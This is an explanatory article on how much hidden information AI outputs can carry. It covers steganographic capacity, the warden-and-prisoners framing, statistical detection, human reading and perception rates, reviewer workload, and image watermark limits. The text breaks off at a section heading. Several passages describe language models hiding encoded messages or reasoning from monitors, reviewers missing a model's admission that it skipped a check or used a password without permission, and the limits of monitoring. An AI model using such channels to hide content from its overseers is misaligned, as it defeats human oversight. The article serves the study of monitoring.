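# How much information AI outputs can carry that human reviewers cannot perceive

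## Hidden information in model outputs and how its amount is measured

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside an ordinary-looking object so that nobody suspects it is there. Herodotus, writing around 440 BC, described two earlier cases. In one, a message was marked on a servant's shaved scalp, and the servant was sent to deliver it once the hair had grown back. Computer files suit this purpose much better, because a picture, a recording or a long text contains a great deal of detail that people don't notice. AI models now produce such files in enormous quantities. Estimates of how much information these files could carry unseen differ by factors of hundreds or thousands, depending on how "unseen" is defined.

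Two colour pictures can look identical side by side on a screen even though every number that encodes their pixels differs. A computer stores each pixel as three numbers, for red, green and blue, and writes each number with eight binary digits, so it ranges from 0 to 255. A picture 256 pixels wide and 256 high therefore contains 196,608 numbers. Flipping the last binary digit of each number changes it by only 1, so a red value of 200 becomes 201 and a blue value of 77 becomes 76.

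If a sender and a recipient have agreed that only these two pictures will ever be sent, the recipient learns only one *bit* from seeing which one arrives. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. If the sender can instead set each last digit freely, there are 2 to the power 196,608 possible pictures, all alike to the eye, and picking one of them conveys 196,608 bits. At eight bits per character, that is 24,576 characters, or roughly four thousand words of English. The ordinary-looking picture is the *cover* and the hidden message is the *payload*. *Capacity* is the largest payload a cover can carry under a stated condition, in this case that the picture looks the same.

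*We Can Hide More Bits* (Petrov, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much information an image can carry by counting the permitted images. Each message needs its own image, so the capacity in bits is the base-2 logarithm of that count. If every possible image is permitted, the capacity equals the uncompressed file size, which is about 1.57 million bits for a 256 × 256 pixel image with three 8-bit colour channels.

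Counting options overstates the free choice when some options are likelier than others, and *entropy* corrects for this. If an option x has probability p(x), the entropy is

H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

the average number of bits of free choice. A last digit that is 0 or 1 with equal chance has an entropy of 1 bit. A digit that is 1 nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits. In a patch of overexposed sky, where every value sits at 255, the entropy is zero and any other value would stand out. A sender who must keep the ordinary statistics of an output intact cannot put in more bits of payload than the output has of entropy, so a noisy photograph offers a lot of room and a predictable sentence very little.

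### The prisoners' problem

The cryptographer Gustavus Simmons introduced the field's standard example in 1983. Two accomplices in widely separated cells want to plan an escape, but they can communicate only through messages carried by the warden's agents. The warden allows the messages as long as he can read them and they look innocent, because he hopes to deceive one prisoner with a forged message from the other. The prisoners accept because they have no other way to communicate, so they must plan their escape in messages the warden can read.

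*An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (Cachin, 2000) uses a version of the prisoners' problem in which the warden sends both prisoners to a stricter jail at the first hint that a letter conceals anything, so he can win without deciphering it. He may also know exactly how their scheme works, but he lacks the secret key they share.

For AI outputs, the sender is the model. The warden is either a *reviewer*, a person who checks the outputs, or an *automated monitor*, a program (often another model) that does the same. The recipient could be a second model, a person with the key, or the same model at a later step in its work. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) adapt the story this way in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, with an "Auditor" as the warden.

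Wang and Moulin's *Perfectly Secure Steganography* distinguishes a passive warden, who only observes messages, from an active warden, who also alters each message before passing it on. American postal censors acted as active wardens during the Second World War when they moved the hands of watches in the mail and reworded telegrams. A reviewer can do the same to a model's output by recompressing a picture or paraphrasing text. The payload that survives such ordinary processing is called the *robust capacity*, and it is usually far smaller than the capacity of an unaltered file.

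The comparison with prisoners only partly fits AI models. A picture with an altered last digit started as another picture, and a warden who obtained the original could compare the two. A model writes its whole output itself, so there is usually no original to compare. Wang and Moulin considered a sender with complete freedom over the cover, who would not need to start from an original or stay close to one. They set the case aside as impractical, partly because realistic covers follow such complicated distributions. They were writing before any program could generate convincing photographs or prose, which models now do routinely.

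Simmons's prisoner scenario also fits model outputs loosely when it comes to intent. His prisoners hide their messages deliberately. When a developer adds a hidden mark to every picture its model generates, the sender who intends to hide something is the developer, not the model.

### Three tests that a hidden payload may pass or fail

"Unseen" can mean that people cannot perceive the payload, that no statistical test can detect it, or that a reader without the key gains nothing usable from it.

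A payload is *imperceptible* if people can do no better than guessing when they try to tell the altered output from the unaltered one. Researchers often use a computed score instead of human viewers, most commonly the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). For eight-bit pictures, PSNR is 20 log₁₀(255/e) decibels, where e is the root-mean-square change in the pixel values. In the two pictures above, every value changes by 1, so the PSNR is 48 decibels. Petrov and colleagues treat anything above 40 decibels as relatively imperceptible, which means e can be as large as about 2.5. PSNR does not depend on where the changes fall, although people notice a flaw more readily in a smooth area than in foliage.

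Whether people notice a hidden mark also depends on how closely they look. In *High-Capacity Robust Watermarking Technology for High-Resolution Images* (2026), the marked images looked the same as the originals at normal size, but magnification revealed traces in some of them, mostly along the edges of the blocks into which the method divides the image. The test images were enlarged from smaller ones and had wide areas of identical pixels, which may have made the traces easier to see. Still, "imperceptible" in this literature generally means that people don't notice the mark when they view the image at normal size and aren't looking for it.

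Statistical detection needs no eyes. Cachin treats the warden's task as a choice between two explanations for the message in front of him. Ordinary outputs follow one probability distribution, P_C, and outputs with a payload follow another, P_S. Their relative entropy, or divergence, is

D(P_C ‖ P_S) = Σ P_C(x) log₂ [P_C(x) / P_S(x)].

This divergence is the average, over ordinary outputs, of the logarithm of how much likelier each output is as an ordinary output than as a payload carrier. It is zero only when ordinary and payload-carrying outputs have identical distributions, in which case the hiding is perfectly secure and the warden can do no better than guess. If the divergence is at most ε, a warden who never accuses an innocent sender must miss at least a fraction 2^(−ε) of the messages that carry a payload. That minimum is 93 percent when ε is 0.1 and about one in a thousand when ε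 is 10.

A payload can be invisible to viewers and still be detectable by the warden. Suppose each last digit in one kind of picture has a 60 percent chance of being 1, independently of the others, and a payload lowers that chance to 50 percent. No viewer will notice the change. The warden can learn almost nothing from a single digit, because the divergence is only 0.03 bits. But the divergences of independent digits add up, so a thousand digits give a total of 29 bits. An ordinary picture will have about 600 ones per thousand digits, give or take 15, and a picture with a payload will have about 500, so the warden can detect the payload by counting the ones.

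Measuring hidden information in real photographs requires more sophisticated counting. Böhme and Westfeld estimate that the last binary digit of each pixel value in a greyscale picture can carry one bit. They find it plausible that nobody would see the change, since neighbouring shades differ by the smallest possible step in brightness, but add that the method is vulnerable to a known statistical attack. Fridrich, Goljan and Du (2001) developed a stronger test in *Reliable Detection of LSB Steganography in Color and Grayscale Images*. The last digits of most photographs look random even without a payload, but they are subtly related to the rest of each pixel value, and a payload disturbs that relation.

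In one trial, they used three steganography programs to fill 5 percent of the last digits in a colour photograph of 1024 by 744 pixels. About half the digits in a random message already match the ones they replace, so close to 2.5 percent of the last digits changed. The test's estimates of that share ran from 2.41 to 2.85 percent, against 0 to 0.33 percent for the untouched photograph. They concluded that in high-quality images the test would miss only messages below about 0.005 bits per pixel, whereas filling every last digit of a colour image stores 3 bits per pixel. For a picture of 256 by 256 pixels, that is about 330 bits instead of 196,608. The test is less precise on small pictures, so the real limit at that size is probably higher, though still far below 196,608 bits.

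*Hiding data inside images using orthogonal moments* (2019) calls the most bits that fit the embedding capacity, and the most that fit with a negligible chance of detection the steganographic capacity. Harmsen and Pearlman (2008), in *Capacity of Steganographic Channels*, argue that a safe capacity depends on the detector as much as on the channel. For example, a crude detector might flag any string of binary digits with more ones than zeros. It lets through eleven of the sixteen possible four-digit strings, so a sender can convey log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits, instead of 4. The figure of 330 bits likewise applies to one detector from 2001. Cachin's definition is much stricter, because a divergence of zero defeats every possible test. A payload is *statistically undetectable* only if it meets this standard, or at least if no feasible test can find it without the key.

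The definition is hard to apply because someone has to know what ordinary outputs look like, as Cachin acknowledged. A message encrypted with a one-time pad, a cipher whose key is as long as the message, is indistinguishable from random digits. It therefore counts as perfectly hidden if the prisoners normally send random digits, but no warden would allow that. Petrov and colleagues point out that the true distribution of natural images is unknown and cannot be estimated. Anwar and colleagues find the requirement circular for a model's written reasoning, because collecting a reference set of innocent texts requires already knowing which texts are innocent. What counts as normal reasoning also varies between models.

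*Usable information* is the information in a signal that a given reader can act on, given that reader's limits. Encryption need not remove any information from a text in the mathematical sense, but a reader with finite computing power and no key can't use what is there. Similarly, someone who reads only English can use little of a French text. Usable information therefore depends on both the output and the reader, and a payload that is useless to one reviewer may be plain to another with better tools. Reviewers can also look for hidden information in how well recipients perform a task. If a recipient does better with a message than without it, and an equally able reader who lacks the code does not, the message contained something that only the recipient could use.

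The tests come apart in quite simple cases:

| Output | People perceive no payload | Statistical tests find no payload | A reader without the key gains nothing usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A photograph whose last digits spell out plain English | Yes | No | No, any program that prints the digits reveals the text |
| The same photograph, with the text encrypted first | Yes | No | Yes |
| An email with a block of encrypted characters in the middle | No | No | Yes |
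| An encrypted payload in a picture from a sender who always picks at random among look-alikes, payload or not | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The bottom row adapts an example of Cachin's and depends on the word "always". Photographers do not pick at random among look-alike pictures, so a payload in a photograph tends to leave a trace. Image and text generators come closer to meeting the row's condition because they draw their outputs at random from a distribution that whoever runs the model can often compute.

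### Too subtle to perceive and too plentiful to read

Looking at the two pictures for longer does not reveal the hidden content, because it lies below the threshold of perception. Reviewers of AI outputs can also miss information because they don't have time to read it. Suppose a model writes thirty thousand words of reasoning and mentions once, in plain English in the middle of the text, that it skipped a check it had been told to run. Anyone who reads that sentence will understand it. But the whole text takes about two hours to read, and a reviewer with forty of them to finish by evening will not get to that sentence.

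People confuse these two shortfalls because both leave something in the output that the reviewer does not know about, but their remedies have little in common. More reviewers or random spot checks help with a long text but do not help detect altered last digits. A statistical test of the kind Fridrich and colleagues built finds altered digits quickly but does not help with a plain sentence that nobody has read. The bit count also means something different in each case. For a payload below the threshold, it measures how much could get past a reviewer who looks at everything, while a damaging sentence in a long text may amount to very few bits.

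Solving a problem of perception can create a problem of time. Magnification exposed some of the marks in the 2026 watermarking experiment, so a reviewer with a zoom function could perceive them. But at eightfold magnification, one screenful of picture becomes sixty-four, which takes much longer to inspect. Long texts can present both problems at once if a payload is hidden in the choice of words and there are too many words to read.

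The shortage of time for review is likely to grow as models work for longer on their own, since longer tasks leave longer records. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a report for the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), draws on 25 expert interviews to map how checking AI systems may get harder. The institute's summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, divides that checking into audits before release, monitoring during use and investigation after incidents. Both the time shortage and hidden payloads can affect all three.

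### Why the capacity figures come from watermarks

Most of the evidence on capacity comes from work on *watermarks*, hidden marks that developers add openly, usually to show that content is AI-made. Petrov and colleagues name Meta AI, Adobe Firefly and Google Imagen among the products that already use them on images. Wang and Moulin list four properties of any hiding scheme: how detectable it is, how close the result stays to the original, how many bits it carries, and how well those bits survive interference. Watermark designers can often disregard detectability because the mark's existence is no secret. They still have to measure the other three, since a mark is worthless if it damages the picture or nobody can read it back.

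*Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), a survey, reports that adding bits to a watermark tends to reduce picture quality, increase reading errors or make the mark less resistant to distortion. Some schemes carry no message, only a "zero-bit" mark that is either present or absent. According to Petrov and colleagues, the best image watermarks hold 100 to 200 bits, or at most 25 characters of text, at more than 40 decibels while surviving common alterations. Their own system reaches 1,024 bits, and they calculate theoretical limits far above that.

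Secret messages can be larger than these numbers. Wang and Moulin proved that a perfectly undetectable payload can never exceed the limit for the corresponding watermarking problem. In some idealised cases, such as a cover made of fair coin flips, the two limits are equal. But the theorem compares theoretical limits under the same conditions. A working watermark of 200 bits shows only that 200 bits are achievable when the mark has to survive changes such as cropping and compression. If nobody crops or compresses the file and the sender only has to escape the human eye, the last digits alone can hold nearly a thousand times as much.

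Capacity is only the room available for a hidden message. In nearly every picture the 196,608 last digits hold noise, and they carry a message only if a sender sets them on purpose and a recipient knows how to read them. There is much less evidence about whether models do anything like this. Anwar and colleagues see early signs of the ability in current language models. Researchers have induced hidden codes by prompting and by further training, and in at least one line of work the behaviour arose when they trained a model against an overseer. Models can reason in simple codes when told to, though less well as the material gets more complex.

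As a possible example of a model hiding information without being asked to, their paper gives an oddly worded passage from the *chain of thought* of OpenAI's o3, the reasoning text that the model writes before its answer. They say it is unclear whether the passage is harmless or an attempt at encoded reasoning. Strange wording is weak evidence of a hidden message, because training can leave harmless quirks in a model's vocabulary, and a competently hidden message would read normally.

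## How much a human reviewer can take in

Reviewers can miss a plainly worded warning in a long output. How often they do depends on their pace and attention as well as on the output. Psychologists have tried since the 1950s to express human pace in bits per second, so their results can seem comparable to file sizes.

### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate from existing data that people act on about 10 bits per second, although their senses gather about a billion. According to Neith, in *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*, they searched earlier studies, popular science articles and Guinness World Records for tasks with a measurable rate. For each task, they worked out how many different actions were possible in the time available and how likely each was. They counted variations that don't affect the task, such as how hard a typist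 strikes a key, as noise.

Typing is their main example. An advanced typist copying a manuscript produces 120 words per minute, or 2 words per second. The number of keys on a keyboard would suggest five or six bits per character, but English is so predictable that a character carries only about 1 bit on average. The rate is therefore

2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s.

In The Transmitter's *Explaining 'the largest unexplained number in brain science'*, Meister describes typing as choosing among roughly a thousand strings of letters that the typist could produce in the next second. Typists rely on the predictability of English, and their speed drops sharply when they copy random characters.

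Slow fingers might explain a low typing rate, so Zheng and Meister looked for a task that separates taking in information from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. A cube has about 2 to the power 65 possible arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. The record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds before starting to solve it, a rate of about 11.8 bits per second.

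Ten bits per second is a rounded figure. The rates in their table range from about 5 bits per second, for memorising binary digits and laboratory reaction-time tests, to 30–50 for recognising an object in half a second. A half-second glance therefore yields at most 15 to 25 bits, which is enough to identify one object among tens of thousands or even millions but far too little to record every pixel.

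The figure of a billion bits per second is even rougher. Zheng and Meister multiply the 270 bits per second that one colour-sensing cell in the eye can transmit by the six million such cells in an eye, which gives 1.6 billion. They put the capacity of the optic nerve, which connects the eye to the brain, at 100 million or less. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, cite an estimate of 10 million for the human retina's output, scaled up from recordings in guinea pigs, and warn that all such figures are accurate only to about a factor of ten. *The restless brain* gives 1 million for the same stage, and 100 or less for conscious awareness. The ratio of 100 million to one between sensing and acting therefore depends heavily on where in the eye the sensing rate is measured. On all these estimates, most of what the eye registers never informs a decision.

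### Does the figure undercount?

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. He said that including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate". He and Andrew Pruszynski published the objection in 2025 as *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*. Xie and Alanwar summarise the objection as saying that the limit holds for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement.

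Zheng and Meister considered unconscious processing mainly as a way of learning from what people see. They discuss kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose visual cortex partly rewired itself to match. The kittens saw edges within a range of only about 40 degrees, while ordinary surroundings contain edges across all 180. A brain that learned this restriction perfectly would gain log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. The calculation suggests that exposure alone teaches the brain very little about the statistics of a scene, but it does not cover the signals that keep a person upright. Meister told Neith that faster unconscious processing is possible in principle, but that he knew of no proven case.

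*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) offers a way to reconcile the two positions. The 10 bits measure how fast a person updates high-level choices, such as which face of the cube to turn next. The grip, finger movements and corrections by touch add nothing to the count, however intricate, because they all serve the same choice. Jiang also leaves open whether plans or meanings flow faster inside the head than behaviour can reveal, since all existing measurements come from behaviour.

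This disagreement matters less for the review of AI outputs, because approving a picture or rejecting a paragraph is a deliberate act, and Sauerbrei called the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. Keeping one's balance may well use thousands of bits per second, but that information doesn't help a reviewer decide whether to approve an output.

People also overestimate how much they see. The eye resolves fine detail only within a few degrees of where it points, but a scene feels sharp and colourful throughout. Zheng and Meister say people have this impression because they can look at any spot they become curious about. A reviewer who feels they have seen a whole image has examined only a few patches of it closely.

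### Reading and speech

For text, a rate in words is more useful than one in bits. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words per minute, with most between 175 and 300. The average for fiction is higher, at 260, because its words are shorter. At 238 words per minute, a thousand-word answer takes a little over four minutes to read, and thirty thousand words take two hours and six minutes.

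Brysbaert concluded that earlier work had overestimated reading speed, and found no evidence that readers can switch to a faster mode, apart from scanning. Scanning a text for a name or a number is much quicker, but it only works if the reader knows what to look for. A reviewer who gets through 30,000 words in half an hour, which is 1,000 words per minute, has scanned the text.

Listening has a similar limit. Presenters typically speak at about 160 words per minute, but *A Lingering Question Addressed* cites several studies in which comprehension stayed high at up to 275, close to the silent reading rate. The limit therefore seems to come largely from understanding language, whether heard or read. Playing a recording faster saves a reviewer a limited amount of time.

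The equivalent rates in bits depend on the conversion method. If a character carries 1 bit, as in the typing example, a person reading 238 words per minute takes in about 20 bits per second, and a person listening to 160 words per minute takes in about 13. Zheng and Meister's table lists 28 to 45 bits per second for reading, which would require 340 to 540 words per minute on the same assumptions.

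The gap is even wider for speech. *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (Coupé, Oh and colleagues, 2019) compared 17 languages and found that speakers convey about 39 bits per second in all of them. Languages with less information per syllable are spoken at more syllables per second, which roughly cancels out the difference. The 39 bits are three times the 13 for listening to English because the study estimated how predictable each syllable is from only the one before it. The 13 comes from the figure of 1 bit per character, which reflects what people can guess from a longer stretch of text. More context makes each word more predictable, so the same speech is counted as fewer bits.

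### Why these rates don't divide into a file size

Dividing the size of an output by 10 bits per second does not give the time needed to review it. The uncompressed picture of 256 by 256 pixels holds about 1.57 million bits, which would take almost 44 hours at that rate, but a viewer recognises what it shows in about half a second. Even after 44 hours, the viewer would not see a message hidden in the last digits of its pixel values.

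A text file that differs in size by less than a tenth takes much longer to review. Thirty thousand English words, at about six characters each including the space and eight bits per character, come to 1.44 million bits. Reading them takes two hours, while the other file needs only a glance.

Dividing file size by 10 bits per second fails because the two numbers measure different things. File size counts all the bits a computer stores, including many that no viewer could perceive and many that are predictable from the rest of the file. The figure of 10 bits per second counts distinctions that change what a person does in a particular task. A reviewer who can answer only "approve" or "reject" outputs at most 1 bit per item, however long the review takes. Reading speed measures how fast people can follow a text, and following a claim is usually quicker than checking whether it is true.

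The division makes sense only when the task is to absorb every digit. In one memory contest, competitors study pages of random binary digits for five minutes and then recite them. The record is 1,467 digits, or 4.9 bits per second. If the record holder could keep up that pace, memorising the picture's 196,608 last digits would take about 11 hours. Someone would then still have to work out whether the digits meant anything.

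### Looking without seeing

Even a reviewer with enough time can look straight at something and fail to notice it. People who concentrate on one task often miss an unexpected object in plain view, an effect psychologists call inattentional blindness. In the classic 1999 demonstration, about half the people counting passes in a basketball video failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the game.

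Drew, Võ and Wolfe tested whether expertise protects against this in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013). They asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, small spots that can be a sign of cancer. A lung scan is a stack of images that the radiologist scrolls through, each showing a thin slice of the chest. The researchers inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan. Twenty of the 24 did not report seeing it. Eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked directly at its location while it was visible.

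The experiment was small, and it is little evidence of how often radiologists miss disease, because the gorilla was not a sign of disease and nobody had asked them to look for it. But it is relevant to the review of AI outputs, where the most serious problem may be one that nobody put on the checklist. A reviewer checking a model's report for wrong figures may miss a sentence about the model using a password without permission. Records of which pages a reviewer opened, or even where they looked, cannot show that they noticed what was there.

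The gorilla was large, and an observer who knew to look for it could have found it. Telling reviewers what else to watch for can therefore help them notice content of this kind.

### Telling AI-made from genuine

Researchers have tested people far more often on whether an image, recording, video or text came from an AI than on whether it contains a hidden message. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants. It defines deepfakes as AI-made media that look or sound real, and includes text. Overall accuracy was 55.5 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

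| Medium | Average accuracy | 95 percent confidence interval | Results pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 62.1% | 38.2–83.2% | 8 |
| Video | 57.3% | 47.8–66.6% | 26 |
| Images | 53.2% | 42.1–64.6% | 18 |
| Text | 52.0% | 37.4–65.9% | 15 |

All four intervals include 50 percent, so people did not do reliably better than guessing in any medium. The intervals also overlap too much to show whether audio is really easier than text. Training with feedback, help from an AI tool and similar measures raised accuracy to about 65 percent.

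Later results are somewhat higher for particular tasks and people. In a 2025 Microsoft study of an online quiz, more than 12,500 people made about 287,000 judgements of images, and 62 percent were right. Players did best with portraits and struggled with landscapes. For text, experience with AI makes a large difference. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) had people who often use AI models for writing read 300 articles, and the majority vote of five such readers was wrong about only one. Some readers are therefore far more accurate than the 52 percent average for text, and Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, also notes that accuracy varies widely between people. All these scores are for the generators available at the time, though, and newer models leave fewer telltale flaws.

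Finding a payload is a different task from recognising AI-made content. Reviewers who check the output of their own company's image model already know that every picture is AI-made, but they don't know which pictures, if any, carry a message. A genuine photograph can carry one too. The clues that help people spot AI content, such as a distorted hand or a favourite phrase, are flaws of the generator and appear with or without a payload. A test of payload detection therefore has to compare altered and unaltered outputs from the same source, as listening tests of watermarked recordings do. Neither the low scores on deepfakes nor the high score of the experienced readers shows whether people would notice a payload.

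### The hours a team has

Even when a reviewer could spot every problem in an output, someone has to find the time to review it. Naito expresses this as

V × L ≤ C,

where V is the number of outputs that need review in a given period, L is the reviewer time each one takes at the required depth, and C is the reviewer time available. If V × L exceeds C, the team must leave some outputs unread or check each one less thoroughly.

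Suppose three reviewers can each do five hours of careful checking a day, five days a week, so C = 75 hours. At 15 minutes per output, the team can properly review 300 outputs a week. Suppose also that 5 percent of outputs contain a serious error, and that a full review catches 80 percent of these errors. The table shows what happens if the number of outputs grows and the team still reviews as many as it can, picked at random, for 15 minutes each.

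| Outputs per week | Hours needed | Share reviewed | Errors present | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 75 | 100% | 15 | 12 | 3 |
| 600 | 150 | 50% | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| 1,200 | 300 | 25% | 60 | 12 | 48 |

When output doubles, the number of errors the team misses each week rises sixfold, from 3 to 18. Naito writes this number as V × p × (1 − d), where V is the number of outputs per week, p is the share of outputs with an error, and d is the chance that the team catches the error. Doubling V doubles the errors, and d falls from 0.8 to 0.4 because half the outputs go unread. The team still catches 12 errors a week, so a manager who tracks only caught errors would see no change.

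The team could instead read every output but spend half as long on each. At 600 outputs a week, this catches more errors only if a review of seven and a half minutes still finds over 40 percent of them. Evidence from patent offices suggests that reviews get worse with less time. Examiners get fewer hours per application when they are promoted, and Naito cites research showing that they then search less and grant more patents, with lower average validity.

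Random sampling also lets a team estimate how many errors it missed. If the team fully reviews a random 300 of 600 outputs, it can estimate that the unread half contains about as many errors as the half it read. A team that skims all 600 cannot make such an estimate, because it doesn't know how much its detection rate has dropped. However, sampling is a poor safeguard when a single bad output can do great harm, because each output in this example has an even chance of going unread.

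A more accurate model may not solve the problem if people respond by using it more. If the error rate halves to 2.5 percent while output grows to 1,200 a week, the team catches 6 errors and misses 24, eight times as many as at the start. From its records, quality would appear to have improved. The team could miss even more than 24, since Naito cites research in which reviewers check less when errors are rare and miss a disproportionate share of them.

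Reading speed sets a minimum for L. In 15 minutes an average reader can read about 3,570 words once, with no time left to check anything. If each output is 30,000 words long, the team can read about 35 a week. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studied logs of AI agents that had failed at their tasks. It excluded seven logs of more than 200,000 characters, on the grounds that no human or model reads logs that long in one pass. At 200,000 characters, a log is about 33,000 words and takes about two hours and twenty minutes to read. An AI model read the remaining logs.

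Hiring more reviewers usually raises C by a fixed amount, while output can grow by a percentage each year. If a team's capacity otherwise stays constant, multiplying it by κ adds ln κ / ln(1 + g) years before the workload exceeds it, where g is the workload's yearly growth rate. Doubling the team adds 2.6 years at 30 percent growth, but only one year if the workload doubles annually. Slowing the growth has a larger effect, so Naito proposes capping the load that institutions admit for review.

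Naito calls the constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions. It applies most strongly where anyone can submit work, as at a patent office. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. A company that reviews its own model's work can generate less of it or leave unreviewed outputs unused. Where a computer can check correctness, as with a formal proof, human reading time no longer limits that part of the review. If people cannot perceive a payload, d is zero whatever the value of C.

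## Images: a picture of 256 by 256 pixels

A picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 colour values, which take up about 1.57 million bits. Almost all the pictures those bits could encode look like coloured static, so Petrov and colleagues count only the pictures that stay close to a given original. Their results range from about 600,000 bits, if nobody alters the file, down to 904 bits after severe cropping. Most practical watermarks for pictures carry 100 to 256 bits.

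### Counting the pictures within a PSNR limit

"Close" here means a high PSNR. A minimum of 42 decibels allows an average squared change of at most 4.10 per colour value, or a typical change of about 2 levels. The squared changes across the whole picture can therefore total at most about 807,000. Because colour values are whole numbers, only a finite number of pictures fit under that cap, and the capacity is the base-2 logarithm of that number.

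Petrov and colleagues treat each picture as a point with 196,608 coordinates. The permitted pictures are the whole-number points inside a ball around the original. No general formula gives the exact number of these points, but the volume of the ball is a good approximation. At 42 decibels, the ball has a radius of about 898 levels, and the choice of a point inside it can carry about 602,000 bits.

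A simpler count gives most of this. If no colour value moves by more than 2 levels, the PSNR cannot fall below 42.1 decibels. Each value then has five options (unchanged, one or two levels up, one or two levels down), which gives

196,608 × log₂ 5 ≈ 456,509 bits.

That is about 57,000 characters, or 9,500 English words. The total is 311,616 bits at 48 decibels, where each value has three options, and 623,232 bits at 36 decibels, where each has nine.

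The 456,509 bits apply to a plain mid-grey picture that nobody processes afterwards. Mid-grey is the most favourable case because every value can move both up and down. In an overexposed patch of sky, the values can only go down, so only three of the five options remain. Petrov and colleagues calculate that even if every value in a picture were at an extreme, the ball would lose at most one bit per colour value, or 196,608 bits in total.

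The simple count also relies on the recipient knowing the original exactly. A recipient without it has to separate the payload from the picture's own detail, which reduces the capacity. Petrov and colleagues base their estimate of this loss on AI image compressors that can reduce a picture of this size to 1,024 codes, each chosen from 1,024 options. These codes can distinguish at most 2 to the power 10,240 pictures, so not knowing which one was the original should reduce the capacity by no more than 10,240 bits. This argument concerns what is possible in principle, and nobody has shown a payload near 400,000 bits that a recipient can read from an unfamiliar photograph at this PSNR.

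### What survives compression, rotation and cropping

Processing reduces capacity by making different pictures identical. If there are N permitted pictures and processing turns at most K of them into any one result, at least N/K distinct pictures remain, so the capacity is at least log₂ N − log₂ K bits. Petrov and colleagues deliberately overestimate K, so their results are conservative lower bounds.

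| Alteration | Capacity at 42 decibels, at least |
|---|---|
| Mirror flip | 602,353 bits |
| Simplified JPEG compression, weakest setting | 27,020 bits |
| Simplified JPEG compression, strongest setting listed | 26,273 bits |
| Mildest crop, enlarged to the original size | 20,958 bits |
| Rotation by 15 degrees | 16,502 bits |
| Rotation by 30 degrees | 14,676 bits |
| Most severe crop, enlarged to the original size | 904 bits |

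A mirror flip only rearranges the pixels, so it doesn't reduce the capacity. The other bounds are probably far too low. At its weakest setting, the simplified compression discards only some of the colour resolution, which halves the number of independent values in the picture. Roughly half the capacity should survive, or about 300,000 bits, but the bound is 27,020 bits.

At 40 decibels, Petrov and colleagues also give less cautious estimates of about 98,000 bits after severe cropping and more than 196,608 after fairly strong simplified compression. They consider these closer to the truth but cannot prove them. They start all the calculations from a picture of 16 by 16 pixels, because larger ones are too hard to compute, and assume that capacity grows in proportion to the number of pixels. The bound of 904 bits is therefore scaled up from about 3.5 bits in the small picture.

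The compression is also a simplified version of JPEG. Real JPEG splits a picture into small blocks, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern, which removes many of the fine ones. Because rounding is difficult to analyse, the simplified version always removes the finest patterns and leaves the others unchanged.

File size provides a check on these estimates. A 20-kilobyte JPEG of the picture contains 160,000 bits, so it cannot carry a payload of 196,608 bits, let alone 456,509. Real compression at that size must therefore be harsher than the less cautious estimate implies. The conservative figure of about 26,000 bits would still fit.

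### Why they blame current methods

Working systems carry far less information than even the conservative bounds. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the watermark that Google has put on more than ten billion images and video frames. The version tested in the paper, which Google offers to partners, carries 136 bits in a picture of 512 by 512 pixels. The rival systems in the comparison carry between 32 and 256 bits, and most of these systems use pictures of 256 by 256.

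Three difficulties could explain the gap. A working watermark has to survive many alterations, sometimes several in a row, while each bound covers only one. It also has to keep the picture looking good by stricter standards than PSNR, and to work on any picture. Petrov and colleagues tested these explanations by removing all three difficulties. They retrained Video Seal, a watermarking system from Meta, to mark a single grey picture, with no alterations and with pixel difference as the only measure of visual quality.

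Video Seal learned to store 512 bits in the grey picture, but at 1,024 it recovered only about 90 percent of the bits. A far simpler network, with one layer to write the message and one to read it, stored 2,048 bits without error at 40.4 decibels. Video Seal also did about as well on a picture of 32 by 32 pixels as on one with 64 times the area, so it did not use the extra space. Sixty-four of the small pictures, at 512 bits each, fill the large one and hold 32,768 bits. The simple count of five options per value gives 456,509 bits.

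These results are good evidence that Video Seal's design wastes capacity. They are weaker evidence of how much a better design could store under realistic conditions, because most of the larger payloads would not survive a crop or a JPEG save. The best evidence for realistic conditions is Chunky Seal, a much larger version of Video Seal that the same team trained on ordinary photographs with the usual alterations. It carries 1,024 bits instead of 256, with a slightly better PSNR (45.3 decibels against 44.4).

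Chunky Seal recovered 99.15 percent of the bits on average across the alterations tested, compared with 99.31 percent for Video Seal. That means about 9 of its 1,024 bits were wrong. If the errors are independent, correcting them leaves room for at most about 950 bits of message. The part of the system that adds the mark had to grow from 11 million adjustable parameters to just over a billion. Scaling alone raised the capacity from 256 bits to 1,024, so 256 was probably not a natural limit, but 1,024 is still far below 26,000.

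### Where PSNR and human vision disagree

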